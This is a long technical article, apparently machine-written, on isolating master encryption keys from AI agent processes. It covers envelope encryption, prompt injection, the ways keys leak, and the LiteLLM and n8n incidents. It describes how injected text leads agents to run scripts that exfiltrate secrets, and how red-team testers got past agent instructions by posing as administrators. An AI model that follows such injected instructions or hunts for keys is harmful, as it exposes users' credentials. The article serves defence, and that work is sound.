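# Keeping AI agents out of the process that holds master encryption keys

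## What a master key does and what a process boundary protects

A master key is an encryption key that encrypts other keys. Companies that hold passwords, API keys and access tokens for many users keep them in an encrypted database called a secret store, and a single master key can unlock all of it. AI agents, programs that let a language model choose and carry out actions, have made it harder to decide where to keep that key. An agent has to log in to services to do its work, so the simplest design puts the agent, the decryption code and the master key in one running program. But the agent also reads web pages, emails and source code written by strangers, and it often runs code the model has just written. Anyone who can steer the agent through that text can therefore act inside the program that holds the master key.

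### Envelope encryption

Secret stores commonly arrange their keys by envelope encryption. Every record has a key of its own, the data key (DEK in much of the literature), and the master key (KEK, for key encryption key) encrypts the data keys. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* sets out the order of work. To write a record, the software:

1. generates a fresh data key locally;
2. encrypts the record with that data key, preferably using 256-bit AES in Galois/Counter Mode, which also detects tampering;
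3. encrypts the data key under the master key, a step known as wrapping;
4. stores the encrypted record together with the wrapped data key.

The software encrypts a record r with its data key d, and encrypts d with the master key M. The store then holds two ciphertexts, c = Enc(d, r) and w = Enc(M, d). To read the record, the software fetches both, recovers d = Dec(M, w), and then recovers r = Dec(d, c). A thief who has c and w but not M cannot recover d, and so cannot decrypt the record.

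Posta's *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* explains why agentgateway, a proxy that adds credentials to agents' requests, uses two layers of keys. The master key is used only on 32-byte data keys, never on the credentials themselves, so it can be kept where the code that handles credentials cannot reach it. Replacing a master key also takes little work. According to AWS's *About data encryption*, the owner re-encrypts the data keys and leaves the data alone. For 100,000 records, that is about 3.2 megabytes of keys, however large the records are.

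At both layers, Agentgateway also mixes details of the record's context into the tag that detects tampering. For the wrapped data key, those details include a value computed from the owner's identity and the service's address. If someone copies Alice's encrypted token into Bob's row, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails.

### What a lost key exposes

In a hypothetical system, one master key protects a store of 100,000 credentials, and an agent makes 200 authenticated calls per task. Even if every call used a different credential, the task would use 200 credentials, or 0.2% of the store. Most tasks would probably use far fewer, because an agent tends to call the same few services repeatedly.

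An attacker who gets one data key can decrypt only one record, and only the version the software encrypted with that key. Google Cloud recommends using a new data key for every write, so the next time a token is refreshed, the new token is encrypted with a key the attacker does not have. Google Cloud also advises against using one data key for two users' data, which limits the damage to one user.

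The master key unwraps all 100,000 data keys. An attacker who copies it along with the database can decrypt the entire store "offline, forever", in Posta's words. The owner can't log or rate-limit the decryption because it happens on the attacker's own machine. A database stolen without the key is only ciphertext, but once the key leaks, even a backup copied a year earlier becomes readable.

Replacing the master key does not repair the loss either. The new key protects later copies of the database, but the attacker can still open the old copy with the old key. The credentials in that copy still work, so the owner has to revoke them at the services that issued them. For this reason, *Protecting secrets*, a set of UT Austin teaching slides, puts revocation first after any leak. In the running example, the owner would have to revoke 100,000 credentials, and many of those revocations would require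 the user to log in again.

### What the operating system keeps apart

A process is a running program together with the memory and other resources the operating system has assigned to it. Its address space is the range of memory addresses it can use. The processor translates those addresses into locations in physical memory, using tables the operating system controls. The same address in two processes therefore normally refers to two different physical locations, and ordinary code in one process has no address for the other's private data. Each process also runs under a user identity, a number the operating system checks when the process opens a file or tries to act on another process.

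A process boundary does not protect a master key from code running inside the same process. Libraries, plug-ins and scripts run by the program's interpreter all share one address space, so any of them can read the bytes of a key held there.

Operating systems let some processes access the memory of others because debuggers need to do so. On Linux, the `ptrace` system call lets one process examine and change another's memory (Linux man-pages, *ptrace(2)*). Linux also presents each process's memory as a file, with access governed by the same family of permission checks (Linux man-pages, *proc_pid_mem(5)*). These checks depend heavily on user identity. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page calls it a "particularly troubling weakness" that a single user can examine the memory of any of their own processes. In its example, a compromised chat program attaches itself to the same user's browser,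 SSH sessions or key-holding agent and extracts credentials. Administrators can use Yama, an optional module, to restrict this access.

According to the UT Austin slides, every process that runs as a file's owner, including a coding agent, can read the file even when its permissions restrict reading to the owner.

Moving the master key into a second process is not enough by itself. If that process runs under the agent's user identity, a hijacked agent may be able to read the key through the debugging interface or from the file it was loaded from. The key-holding process needs a different user identity, and the agent must not have administrator (root) rights, since root can reach every process. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), a design that keeps credentials out of agents, likewise states that its guarantees assume that the operating system isolates processes correctly and that the attacker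 has neither root nor control of the kernel.

### What an agent is, and how text can take it over

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The model picks the next action. The tools are programs that carry out actions, such as a web search, a file write or a shell command. The control loop is ordinary code that connects the two. It builds a list of messages from standing instructions, stored memory, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends the list to the model. If the model returns a tool call, the loop runs the tool, adds the output to the list and sends the longer list back. It repeats this until the task is finished or it reaches its step limit.

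Many agents also include code that the model writes or fetches and then runs. This code may run inside the control loop's process or in a new one that the loop starts. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for agent logins, counts "the model-driven process and everything it spawns" as the agent and treats all of it as untrusted. That definition is the right one for deciding where to keep keys, because a child process normally inherits its parent's user identity and therefore its parent's access.

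An agent's message list holds both the user's request and the text of a stranger's web page, and the model has no dependable way to tell which of them carries authority. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the injection direct when the attacker controls part of the user's input, and indirect when the agent retrieves the instructions from a web page or document.

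*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example. Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her private account number and reads the email, which contains an instruction to fetch a web address. Alice's request didn't call for fetching anything, but the agent fetches the address with her account number inside it, which gives the number to whoever runs that website.

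An attack on a coding agent can give the attacker full control of a process. The UT Austin slides describe a demonstration that the security group 0DIN published in June 2026. Researchers asked a coding agent, Claude Code, to get a freshly downloaded project running. The agent ran a setup command recommended in a routine error message. The setup script fetched an attacker-controlled text record from the internet and executed its contents, which gave the attacker a remote shell with the developer's rights. The malicious command never appeared in the project's files, so reading them carefully would not have revealed it. If the developer's process had held a master key, the attacker could have read it.

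Relying on software to detect injected text is a large risk when 100,000 credentials are at stake. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested detectors that look for signs of an attack in the model's internal state. Detectors trained in the standard way flagged attacks, but they also flagged a median 98% of harmless look-alikes, even in applications included in their training data. Better training data reduced the false alarms, but the detectors then missed more attacks in new applications. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, conclude from earlier studies that no published defence fully prevents injection. It seems safer to assume that an attacker will control the agent process at some point, and to ask what is in its memory when that happens.

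### Using a credential and holding the master key

Most credentials of this kind are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has them. Jin and colleagues observe that an agent holding one can both use it and reveal it, though its task only requires using it. An agent can be allowed to use a credential without being able to reveal it. In the system that Kenney and colleagues tested, their own company's product, the agent names a connection such as "GitHub", and software that the agent cannot access adds the credential to the outgoing request. An authenticated call to GitHub succeeded although the code that made it contained no credential. This result is evidence about API credentials, and Kenney and colleagues did not verify how the product manages its encryption keys.

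Credentials are harder to keep separate from the agent when a command-line program needs a token in its own environment. If the agent starts such a program, the token enters a process that the agent can probably read. A designer might accept that risk for one low-value token.

An agent does not need to hold the master key to do a user's work. Suppose the task is to list the open issues in a software project. The agent needs the list. Fetching the list requires a GitHub token, decrypting the token requires its data key, and unwrapping the data key requires the master key. But no outside service accepts a master key as a login, and no tool that an agent calls to do a user's work takes one as an argument. Holding the master key would only let the agent open records that the task does not involve. Even an agent that administers the store can request a key change without seeing a key.

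In the running example, suppose a broker, a separate process that decrypts credentials for the agent, gives the agent a decrypted credential for each call. Even with this weak design, a hijacked agent can collect at most 200 credentials in a task. With the master key in its memory and access to the database, it can collect 100,000. If the broker makes the calls itself and returns only the results, the agent collects no credentials, although an attacker can still misuse any calls the broker allows.

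### The older principle

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program should run with only the privileges its job requires. The paper also described a "protected subsystem", in which code and data are enclosed in their own domain and other programs can call it only at designated entry points. A broker that holds a master key fits that description closely.

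The best-known example is OpenSSH, the standard program for remote login. Its server used to keep superuser rights throughout each connection, partly because it needed a private key to prove its identity. A single bug in the code that parsed network traffic could therefore give an attacker control of the machine. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split the server into a large unprivileged child process and a small privileged one, the monitor. The child handles all the network traffic, runs under an otherwise unused user identity, and can see only an empty directory in the file system. The monitor answers requests from the child that appear in a short table of permitted ones, and shuts down if the child makes any other request. The child can request a signature made with the private key, but no permitted request returns the key itself.

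After the split, about 68% of the code, including libraries, ran without privilege. The change touched only 2% of OpenSSH's existing lines and added about 3,000 new ones. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference within the measurement error. Provos and colleagues also examined known security holes in OpenSSH and in a compression library it used, and found that the split would have contained them. OpenSSH later made privilege separation mandatory.

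The analogy with agents holds for theft of the key but is weaker for its misuse. OpenSSH's programmers could specify in advance every request that an uncompromised child process would make, and in what order. A model chooses the services and arguments for an agent's 200 calls while the task is running, so it is much harder for a broker to distinguish a legitimate request from a hijacked one.

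## Find the ways a key can leak from a process shared with an agent

A security review starts with theft of the master key, because a process boundary can prevent it. The reviewer takes a design where the agent and the key still share a process, lists every place that holds the key or a copy of it while the program runs, and asks who could read each one. Almost all the published evidence concerns API keys and access tokens, but it applies fairly well to master keys because most of these leaks depend on where the secret is held and hardly at all on what it unlocks.

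### Why hiding the key from the prompt is not enough

People use the word "leak" both when a secret enters the model's context, meaning its message list, and when code in the process can read a secret that never enters that context.

A secret in the context is dangerous because agent software keeps so many copies of what the model reads. Kenney and colleagues describe the exposure of API credentials as a chain of five stages:

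1. Introduction: someone puts a reusable secret into a chat message, a prompt template, a source file, a tool definition or a configuration file.
2. Propagation: the software copies the secret into conversation history, logs, the agent's long-term memory, generated code and error messages.
3. Trigger: an injected instruction, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model mistake leads the agent to disclose or misuse the secret.
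4. Execution: the secret gives access to everything its permissions cover, which may include deleting data or spending money.
5. Persistence: the secret keeps working outside the agent, the session and the company it came from.

Kenney and colleagues argue that a designer can eliminate introduction and propagation by keeping the credential out of both the model's context and any runtime state that the agent's code can read. A key hidden only from the prompt can still leak through that runtime state.

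Suppose a company's agent process loads the master key at start-up to decrypt access tokens. The key doesn't appear in any prompt, transcript or log. The agent then reads a web page with a hidden instruction to run a diagnostic script. The script runs inside the agent process, reads the key from memory and sends it to an outside server. The script's text passed through the model but the key did not, so a filter that checks the model's input and output for secrets would not have found it.

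Code that can read a secret can also put it into the agent's context later. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests in which the company's AI Red Team, its in-house attackers, tried to exploit a range of agents. Even where network restrictions blocked direct theft, the testers could often get an agent to print secrets from its environment in the chat by making a series of small requests.

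The five stages need some adjusting for a master key because an attacker uses it offline on a copied database. The listed triggers all work through the model, but a malicious library can steal a key without involving the model.

Encryption at rest, which encrypts files and databases in storage, protects them from someone who steals a disk or a backup. It does little to protect a master key in use, because the key must be in memory unencrypted when software uses it to unwrap a data key.

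### Environment variables and configuration files

Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts. Operators often pass secrets this way because it keeps the secrets off the disk. NVIDIA considers that reasonable when only the operator's own code runs in the container. Once an agent can run commands there, one ordinary command prints every variable, and any program the agent starts normally inherits them all. To steal the key, an attacker only has to get the agent to run that command or read one file. Encryption at rest doesn't help, because the variable contains the key in plain form.

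Kenney and colleagues probed their sandbox for credentials and found none. It had 20 environment variables, none of which matched the patterns of common credentials. The agent's code could read the file in which Linux lists those variables, but the file held no secret. None of the 12 usual locations for credential files existed. A reviewer can run the same checks for a master key, but should search for the key's actual value because a random 32-byte key has no recognizable prefix.

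An agent that runs under the same user account as the owner of a configuration file can read that file. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because the operating system decrypts the file for every process with permission to read it. An operator can encrypt the file separately, but then the program needs another key to open it, and that key must also be kept where the agent can't read it. Command-line programs add to the risk by saving logins in predictable places. The NVIDIA testers found tokens in code repositories, settings files, shell histories and the files where these programs cache credentials.

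Keys can also leak through configuration files, which developers copy and publish. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* reports that GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found 24,008 unique secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes applications' requests to many AI providers, accidentally released a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running agents. The team noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, the leak happened on 27 May 2026, and an attacker used the key on 10 October. Through it, the attacker obtained a GitHub token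 with owner-level access to all the project's repositories. On 21 October the attacker published a malicious release, which users downloaded about 49,000 times.

This "master key" gave access to a tool, and neither report describes it as an encryption key. But deleting an exposed file protects an encryption key no more than it protected LiteLLM's key.

A master key stored in a managed key service can still leak this way if the login to that service is in a file. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* recounts an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026. An attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub, found an application's login secret and signed in with it. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing keys and secrets.

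### Objects in the language runtime

Once a Python or JavaScript program has loaded a key, the key is an object in memory that other code in the same interpreter can often reach by following references. That code can import the module that holds the key, or get a list of live objects from the runtime. It can also replace the decryption function with one that records the key. Python's "private" names are only a convention. JavaScript can hide a variable more thoroughly, but the key still has to pass through functions that other code may be able to alter.

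An attacker therefore needs to run code inside the interpreter but doesn't need an operating system bug. Encryption at rest doesn't help because the program has already loaded the key. Some designs also encrypt the key in memory, but the decryption code and any secret it uses are in the same interpreter.

Some products try to restrict what user-written code can reach within one interpreter. A series of flaws in n8n, a workflow automation tool, has shown that these restrictions are hard to get right.

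### Leftover data in reused memory

When a program finishes with a piece of memory, the bytes usually stay there until something overwrites them. The program may reuse that memory for a network reply or a temporary file. If a bug makes it send more bytes than it wrote, the reply can include leftover pieces of a key. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that became public in 2014, let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, including private keys.

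The attacker has to find and trigger a bug of this kind, or already have code in the process that can read raw memory. Encryption at rest doesn't protect the leftover bytes, because they are the plain key. The operating system normally clears memory before giving it to another process, so the leftover bytes stay in the process that used the key. Decrypting in a separate process therefore keeps them away from the agent.

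Programs can also overwrite secrets as soon as they have used them. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a draft specification for keeping long-lived credentials away from agents, requires this. The component that delivers credentials must fetch each one, use it to create a short-lived token and erase it immediately. Erasing secrets is difficult in Python or JavaScript, where a program can't overwrite a string in place and the runtime may have made copies.

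Erasure also works better for a single credential, which a program needs only briefly, than for a master key. In the running example of 200 authenticated calls per task, the program may need the master key 200 times, so it must either keep the key in memory throughout or fetch it again for every call. Memory hardening, such as locking the key's memory so that it is never written to disk, reduces stray copies but doesn't stop code in the same process from reading the original.

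### Crash dumps and logs

When a program crashes, the operating system can save a copy of its memory, called a core dump, for debugging. The dump may contain any key that was in memory at the time. To get the key, an attacker must be able to read the dump where it is stored, which could be a folder on the same machine or an outside crash-reporting service. A hijacked agent may also be able to cause the crash, since it runs in the process.

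Encryption at rest prevents someone who steals the disk from reading the dump on it. But any process with permission to open the file can still read it, and so can anyone who receives it in a bug report. The worst case is probably a backup that includes both the dump and the secret store, because anyone who can read the backup then has both the ciphertext and the key that decrypts it.

Secrets usually get into logs by accident. For example, an error handler records a failed request along with its login header, or a debugging option prints all of a program's settings at start-up. An attacker then only needs to read the logs, which companies tend to share with more people and systems than can access a secret store. Encrypting the logs helps if someone steals the storage, but not if the attacker has an account that can search them.

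Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that LiteLLM warned of such leaks in October 2026, having seen cases in which Claude Code put a user's GitHub token into the body of a response. A gateway that logs response bodies would store the token too. LiteLLM initially believed that an attacker had got in through a software vulnerability and taken tokens from its logs. In its later root-cause analysis, it attributed the break-in to the unrevoked key and said that the attacker had extracted a token from the agent platform. The incident is therefore good evidence that tokens can end up in logs, but weaker evidence that this attacker found them there.

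### A malicious library in the process

Most programs load libraries written by other people, so an attacker only has to get malicious code into one version of one library that the process loads. The attack works without prompt injection, and encryption at rest can't prevent it, because the library runs in the same process that holds the decrypted secrets.

Attackers had already compromised LiteLLM this way in March 2026. Sonatype's researchers point out in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) that the package often has access to API keys, environment variables and other sensitive settings because it sits between applications and several AI providers.

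The attackers, a criminal group called TeamPCP, began with Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua. Aqua was replacing its credentials after an earlier breach, but this took several days, and the company later said the attacker could have used a token that was still valid to steal the new credentials. On 19 March the group published an altered version of Trivy. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically, so the altered version could read the build machine's environment, including the tokens that authorise new LiteLLM releases.

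On 24 March TeamPCP used those tokens to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 hid the malicious code in the gateway's server file, and version 1.82.8 also added a start-up file. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* reports that the start-up file made the code run whenever any Python process started in the affected environment, even if nothing used LiteLLM. The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and the private keys of web servers, and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own.

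PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image specified exact versions of its libraries and so never installed the new releases.

Hartman cites this attack as evidence against keeping many long-lived credentials in one process, and estimates the loss at more than 300 GB of compressed credentials and about 500,000 corporate identities. Accounts closer to the stolen data do not support those figures. LiteLLM's update gives no total. The security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153 GB archive of the stolen material, containing 433,909 files, and described it in InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*. Hudson Rock traced 118,829 of the files, about 27%, to 2,488 corporate domains.

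A second company, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations but stressed that these were not confirmed breaches. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) describes CloudSEK's data as separate, but it consisted of about 434,000 files, so the two companies may well have analysed the same data. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed with several victims that the data was genuine.

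The figure of 500,000 may have started as a count of exfiltration incidents, not identities. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, says BleepingComputer reported about 500,000 such incidents, many of them possibly duplicates. One machine can send stolen data many times, so the number of incidents doesn't show how many identities were stolen. Hudson Rock's figures are better, though the company sells access to the data and many of the files have no identifiable owner.

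The files that Hudson Rock traced came from build runners, machines that assemble and test software automatically. Many of those machines probably installed LiteLLM only because another package required it. The files are strong evidence that a library can take everything in its environment, but weaker evidence for Hartman's point about concentration, because they don't show how many gateways lost the provider keys they held for a whole company.

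The malicious release of October 2026 came closer to that case. It also ran at every Python start, and it tried to read the database table where LiteLLM's gateway stores credentials for AI providers. If an operator encrypts such a table with a master key but keeps the key in an environment variable, malware that collects both can decrypt the table.

### Code the model writes

For this last route, the attacker only has to control some text that the agent reads. If the agent can run code, the attacker can inject an instruction to run a script. The script has the same access as the rest of the process, so encryption at rest again doesn't protect the key.

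In some of the NVIDIA tests, asking the agent to write and run a Python script was enough to gain full remote control. Lists of approved commands gave limited protection because developers need agents to run test suites and install packages, and both execute whatever code the project or package contains. Some agents had no command tool but could write files, which can be enough to gain control if another program later executes one of those files.

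When the team managed to exploit an agent, it typically found the same four weaknesses:

- people who had no business with the agent could use it;
- its tools could run arbitrary code;
- nothing restricted its outgoing network connections;
- it could read secrets in plain text.

Many of the agents' owners had relied on written instructions to keep the model from taking dangerous actions. The testers often got past these by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. Restricting network connections slowed the testers down considerably, since they had to do everything through the agent. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many had each weakness, so a reviewer can use its findings to decide what to check but not to estimate how common each problem is.

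Code that runs in a new process can still expose secrets if it keeps its parent's privileges, as a flaw in LiteLLM's gateway shows. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that a feature for testing connections to outside tools ran any command a user supplied, in a separate process with the gateway's privileges. Any user with a valid key could do this, however limited their role, and researchers at Horizon3.ai found that a flaw in another component let attackers do it without a key. They warned that attackers could steal the secrets the gateway stored. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the LiteLLM flaw, though no details of those attacks were public.

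### Do agents look for secrets?

A hijacked agent has to find the key before it can send it anywhere, so a designer might try to slow it down by storing the key somewhere obscure. GitGuardian tested how well an agent can search, using a version of ARTEX without a dedicated secret scanner. ARTEX is an open-source framework in which AI agents probe systems for weaknesses. The researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some in configuration files and others in old commits or on side branches. Some prompts told the agent to look for exposed secrets, while others only asked it to assess the repository's security.

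Help Net Security reports that the agent found eight of the nine credentials in every run where it investigated. It started searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt hadn't mentioned credentials. One key it recovered had been added to the repository in one commit and deleted in the next. The agent then refused to use any of the credentials.

The setting made this result more likely, because ARTEX exists to attack systems and anyone assessing a repository's security would think to look for secrets. The test doesn't show that an agent asked to summarise an email would do the same, and it involved files, not the memory of a running process. But the agent needed only `git` and `grep`, everyday programs for viewing a project's history and searching text. Reading environment variables requires nothing more advanced, so an unusual variable name or file path is unlikely to protect a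 master key for long.

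## How n8n moved user code out of the process that holds its key

n8n is an open-source platform on which people build automated workflows from ready-made steps called nodes. One node might read a web form, another look up the sender in a sales database, and another post a message to Slack. Users can also write their own JavaScript or Python in the Code node. By default, every 1.x version ran that code in the same process as the key to all the credentials n8n stored. In December 2025, n8n 2.0 made a separate process the default, so flaws found before and after that release show what the change achieved. Two research teams went after the encryption key itself, not just API credentials, and got it.

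### The key and where it sits

The key is called `N8N_ENCRYPTION_KEY`. According to n8n's *Set a custom encryption key*, the software creates it at first launch and saves it in a settings folder, unless the operator supplies one through an environment variable. n8n encrypts each credential before writing it to the database. Every n8n process that uses the database needs the same key, including the workers that run workflows in larger installations. Running a workflow on a worker therefore doesn't separate its code from the key.

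In a default installation, the database is in the same folder as the key. GitGuardian points out that anyone who can read files there can copy both and decrypt every stored credential offline. In the version its researchers studied, n8n also used the key in signing login sessions, so anyone who had it could forge sessions for users who log in through an outside identity provider and for invited users who hadn't finished registering.

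In these versions, `N8N_ENCRYPTION_KEY` normally encrypted the credentials directly. n8n has since added data keys, which encrypt the credentials and are themselves encrypted with `N8N_ENCRYPTION_KEY`. n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* describes this arrangement as the default from version 3.0 and optional on 2.x. The change makes `N8N_ENCRYPTION_KEY` a master key in the strict sense, but it gives little extra protection if the n8n process is hijacked, because that process holds the master key and can fetch the encrypted data keys from the database.

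In *n8n Sandbox Escape*, Cohen (2026) advised users of affected versions to rotate the key, but this is hard because n8n has no command that changes the key on an existing database. The operator has to export the credentials in plain text and import them into a new instance with a new database. As after any master-key leak, the operator must also replace each stored credential at the service that issued it.

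### Five disclosed flaws

Five flaws made public between December 2025 and March 2026 show how much depended on where the code ran. Each has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of software flaws. For the Python flaw, the table uses GitLab's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025) and *CVE-2025-68668* from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61917* (2026) and *CVE-2026-27496* (2026) describe the memory leaks, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25053* (2026) describes the file read. The fixed version for the expression flaw comes from Cohen.

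| Flaw | Made public | Affected versions | Process that ran the code | Key within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68668: Python sandbox escape | 26 December 2025 | 1.0.0 to before 2.0.0 | Main n8n process | Yes |
| CVE-2025-61917: leftover memory | 4 February 2026 | 1.65.0 to before 1.114.3 | Task runner | Not shown |
| CVE-2026-25049: expression sandbox escape | 4 February 2026 | Before 2.4.0 | Main n8n process | Yes, and Cohen's team extracted it |
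| CVE-2026-25053: commands and file reads through the Git node | 4 February 2026 | Before 1.123.10, and 2.x before 2.5.0 | Main n8n process | Yes, and GitGuardian extracted it |
| CVE-2026-27496: leftover memory | 25 March 2026 | Before 1.123.22, 2.x before 2.9.3, and 2.10.0 | Task runner | Not shown |

All five required a logged-in user, usually one who could create or edit workflows. That requirement offers limited protection. GitGuardian found 4,576 n8n API tokens in public GitHub commits, and 321 of the 896 instances it could reach accepted at least one of them. Cohen adds that an attacker can hide malicious code in a workflow template and wait for someone to import it. Anyone who hijacked an AI agent with permission to edit workflows would also meet the requirement.

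### Filters in the main process

For Python, the 1.x versions used Pyodide, a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly (a portable program format), and n8n added a list of blocked functions. n8n reworked this sandbox in April 2025, according to a copy of its changelog at Yarn (2025), but in October two researchers at the security company Cyera reported that they could still escape it. *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes two independent ways to do so, each needing only two lines of code. Either let the researchers run operating system commands with the n8n process's privileges. They could also edit the live database and promote an ordinary user to owner, with access to every credential in the organisation.

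Tokarev and Itach blame the use of a blocklist more than the particular gaps in it. A blocklist works only if its developers think of every dangerous function and every route to it, and keep doing so as the language and its libraries change. The researchers recommend running user code in an environment that lacks the privileges to start programs or read secrets, so code that gets around the blocklist still can't do either.

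Expressions are short pieces of JavaScript that users can put into almost any field of a node, for example to convert an email address to lower case. n8n passed each one through several layers of checks before running it on the server, and Cohen thought the design was good. His team still bypassed the checks on 21 December 2025. n8n had released a patch by 23 December, but the team got past it the next day. Bypassing the checks let the team read `N8N_ENCRYPTION_KEY` and decrypt every credential in the database. n8n released a more thorough fix in January.

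The escape also worked on n8n's own cloud service. The container there ran without root privileges and couldn't reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which can provide credentials. Those limits didn't protect the encryption key, which was in the same container as the code. Cohen warned that an attacker might also reach other customers' data, but his team didn't demonstrate this.

The January filter may hold. Cohen says it dealt with the root cause, which the December patch had not. But an operator has no good way to confirm that a filter is complete, and with the key in the same process, one more gap would expose the whole store. Filters for two languages had failed within a few months, one of them twice, which is a poor record for the only barrier protecting the key.

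### Task runners in a child process and in a container

n8n's answer for the Code node was the task runner, a separate program that executes users' code. n8n's *Set up task runners* explains the sequence. The runner connects to a "task broker" inside n8n, picks up a piece of code, executes it and sends back the result. Despite its name, the task broker only distributes work and doesn't decrypt credentials for anyone. Runners for Python were optional from version 1.111.0 and became the default in 2.0, according to Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node*, a copy of n8n's advisory.

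In internal mode, n8n starts the runner as a child process. The runner has its own memory, but it runs on the same host as n8n, under the same user and group, so it can open the same files, including the one that holds the key. Code that escapes the runner's sandbox has the same access as n8n. n8n calls this mode "insecure by design" and advises against it on any instance that holds sensitive data.

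In external mode, the runners run in a separate container alongside n8n's. That container has its own files and environment variables, and it doesn't contain the key or the database unless the operator adds them. The main remaining link is the network connection to the task broker, which the runner opens with a shared token. A large installation needs one runner container for every worker, and the container's version must match n8n's.

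n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends several further restrictions on the runner container:

- run it as an unprivileged user;
- make its file system read-only, apart from a small temporary folder;
- use an image without a shell or package manager;
- block attempts to read processes' environment variables through the file system.

Even an ordinary container removes the direct route from a user's script to the key file, though how well containers confine hostile code is a broader question.

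### What flaws in the runner could reach

After the move, two memory leaks in the runner could let a user's code read data that earlier work had left in the runner's memory, possibly including secrets and tokens. n8n fixed one leak in version 1.114.3, but the second affected later releases. According to the second leak's advisory, as GitLab reproduces it, the impact in external mode is limited to data within the runner process. The earlier advisory has no such statement, and neither one mentions the encryption key.

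The contrast with internal mode is a little puzzling, since an internal runner also has its own memory. The key could leak from that memory only if it was there, for example in the runner's environment variables, and the advisories give no evidence that it was. In either mode, a leak is more likely to expose other users' data. n8n's *Task runners* lists a default of five concurrent tasks per runner, so one person's workflow might read data left behind by another's.

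Escapes from the runner's Python sandbox are a better test of the separation, because the attacker gains control of the process and doesn't have to rely on leftovers. Researchers or users kept finding them:

- CVE-2026-25115, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) dates to 4 February 2026, let a user run code outside the sandbox. In external mode the escape ends in the runner's container, with a lower risk of spreading, according to the copy of the advisory in Corgea's *n8n has a Python sandbox escape*.
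- CVE-2026-42234 gave a user control of the runner container. n8n fixed it in versions 1.123.32, 2.17.4 and 2.18.1 (Corgea's *n8n has a Python Task Runner Sandbox Escape Vulnerability*).
- CVE-2026-49444, from June 2026, had the same consequence (GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026)).
- A further gap in the Python filter, also from June, could expose the runner's environment variables on instances with a non-default setting (GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026)).

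The filters kept failing after n8n moved them. But an attacker who got through one in external mode was in a container without the key, whereas one who escaped the Pyodide sandbox in 1.x was already in the process that held it. The judgement that external mode limits the damage is n8n's own, but it fits the layout of the two containers, and both Cohen and the Cyera researchers recommend this kind of isolation.

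Internal mode offers less protection because an attacker who escapes the runner can read the key from n8n's settings file. Most of the security gain therefore comes from giving the runner different files and a different user identity, rather than from running it as a second process.

### Code that stayed beside the key

Task runners execute only the code in Code nodes. Expressions still ran in the main process when n8n 2.0 came out, so Cohen's escape worked on version 2.0.3 of the cloud service. An operator who had set up external runners would have been just as exposed.

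The Git node, which copies and updates code repositories, also ran in the process that holds the key. Through CVE-2026-25053, a user could run system commands or read any file that the n8n process could read. GitGuardian reproduced the attack and used it to read the encryption key from the settings file. The same access extends to the default database. External runners don't prevent this attack because the Git node doesn't use them.

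n8n disclosed two related flaws later in 2026. GCVE (2026) lists CVE-2026-27498, published on 25 February, which let users run commands by combining file writing with Git operations. In May came another way to read files through the Git node, with a warning in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44790* (2026) that it could lead to full compromise. Versions before 1.123.43, 2.20.7 and 2.22.1 had this flaw, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44790* (2026). GitGuardian counted 48 CVEs for n8n since January 2026, several of which gave attackers code execution or file access on the host.

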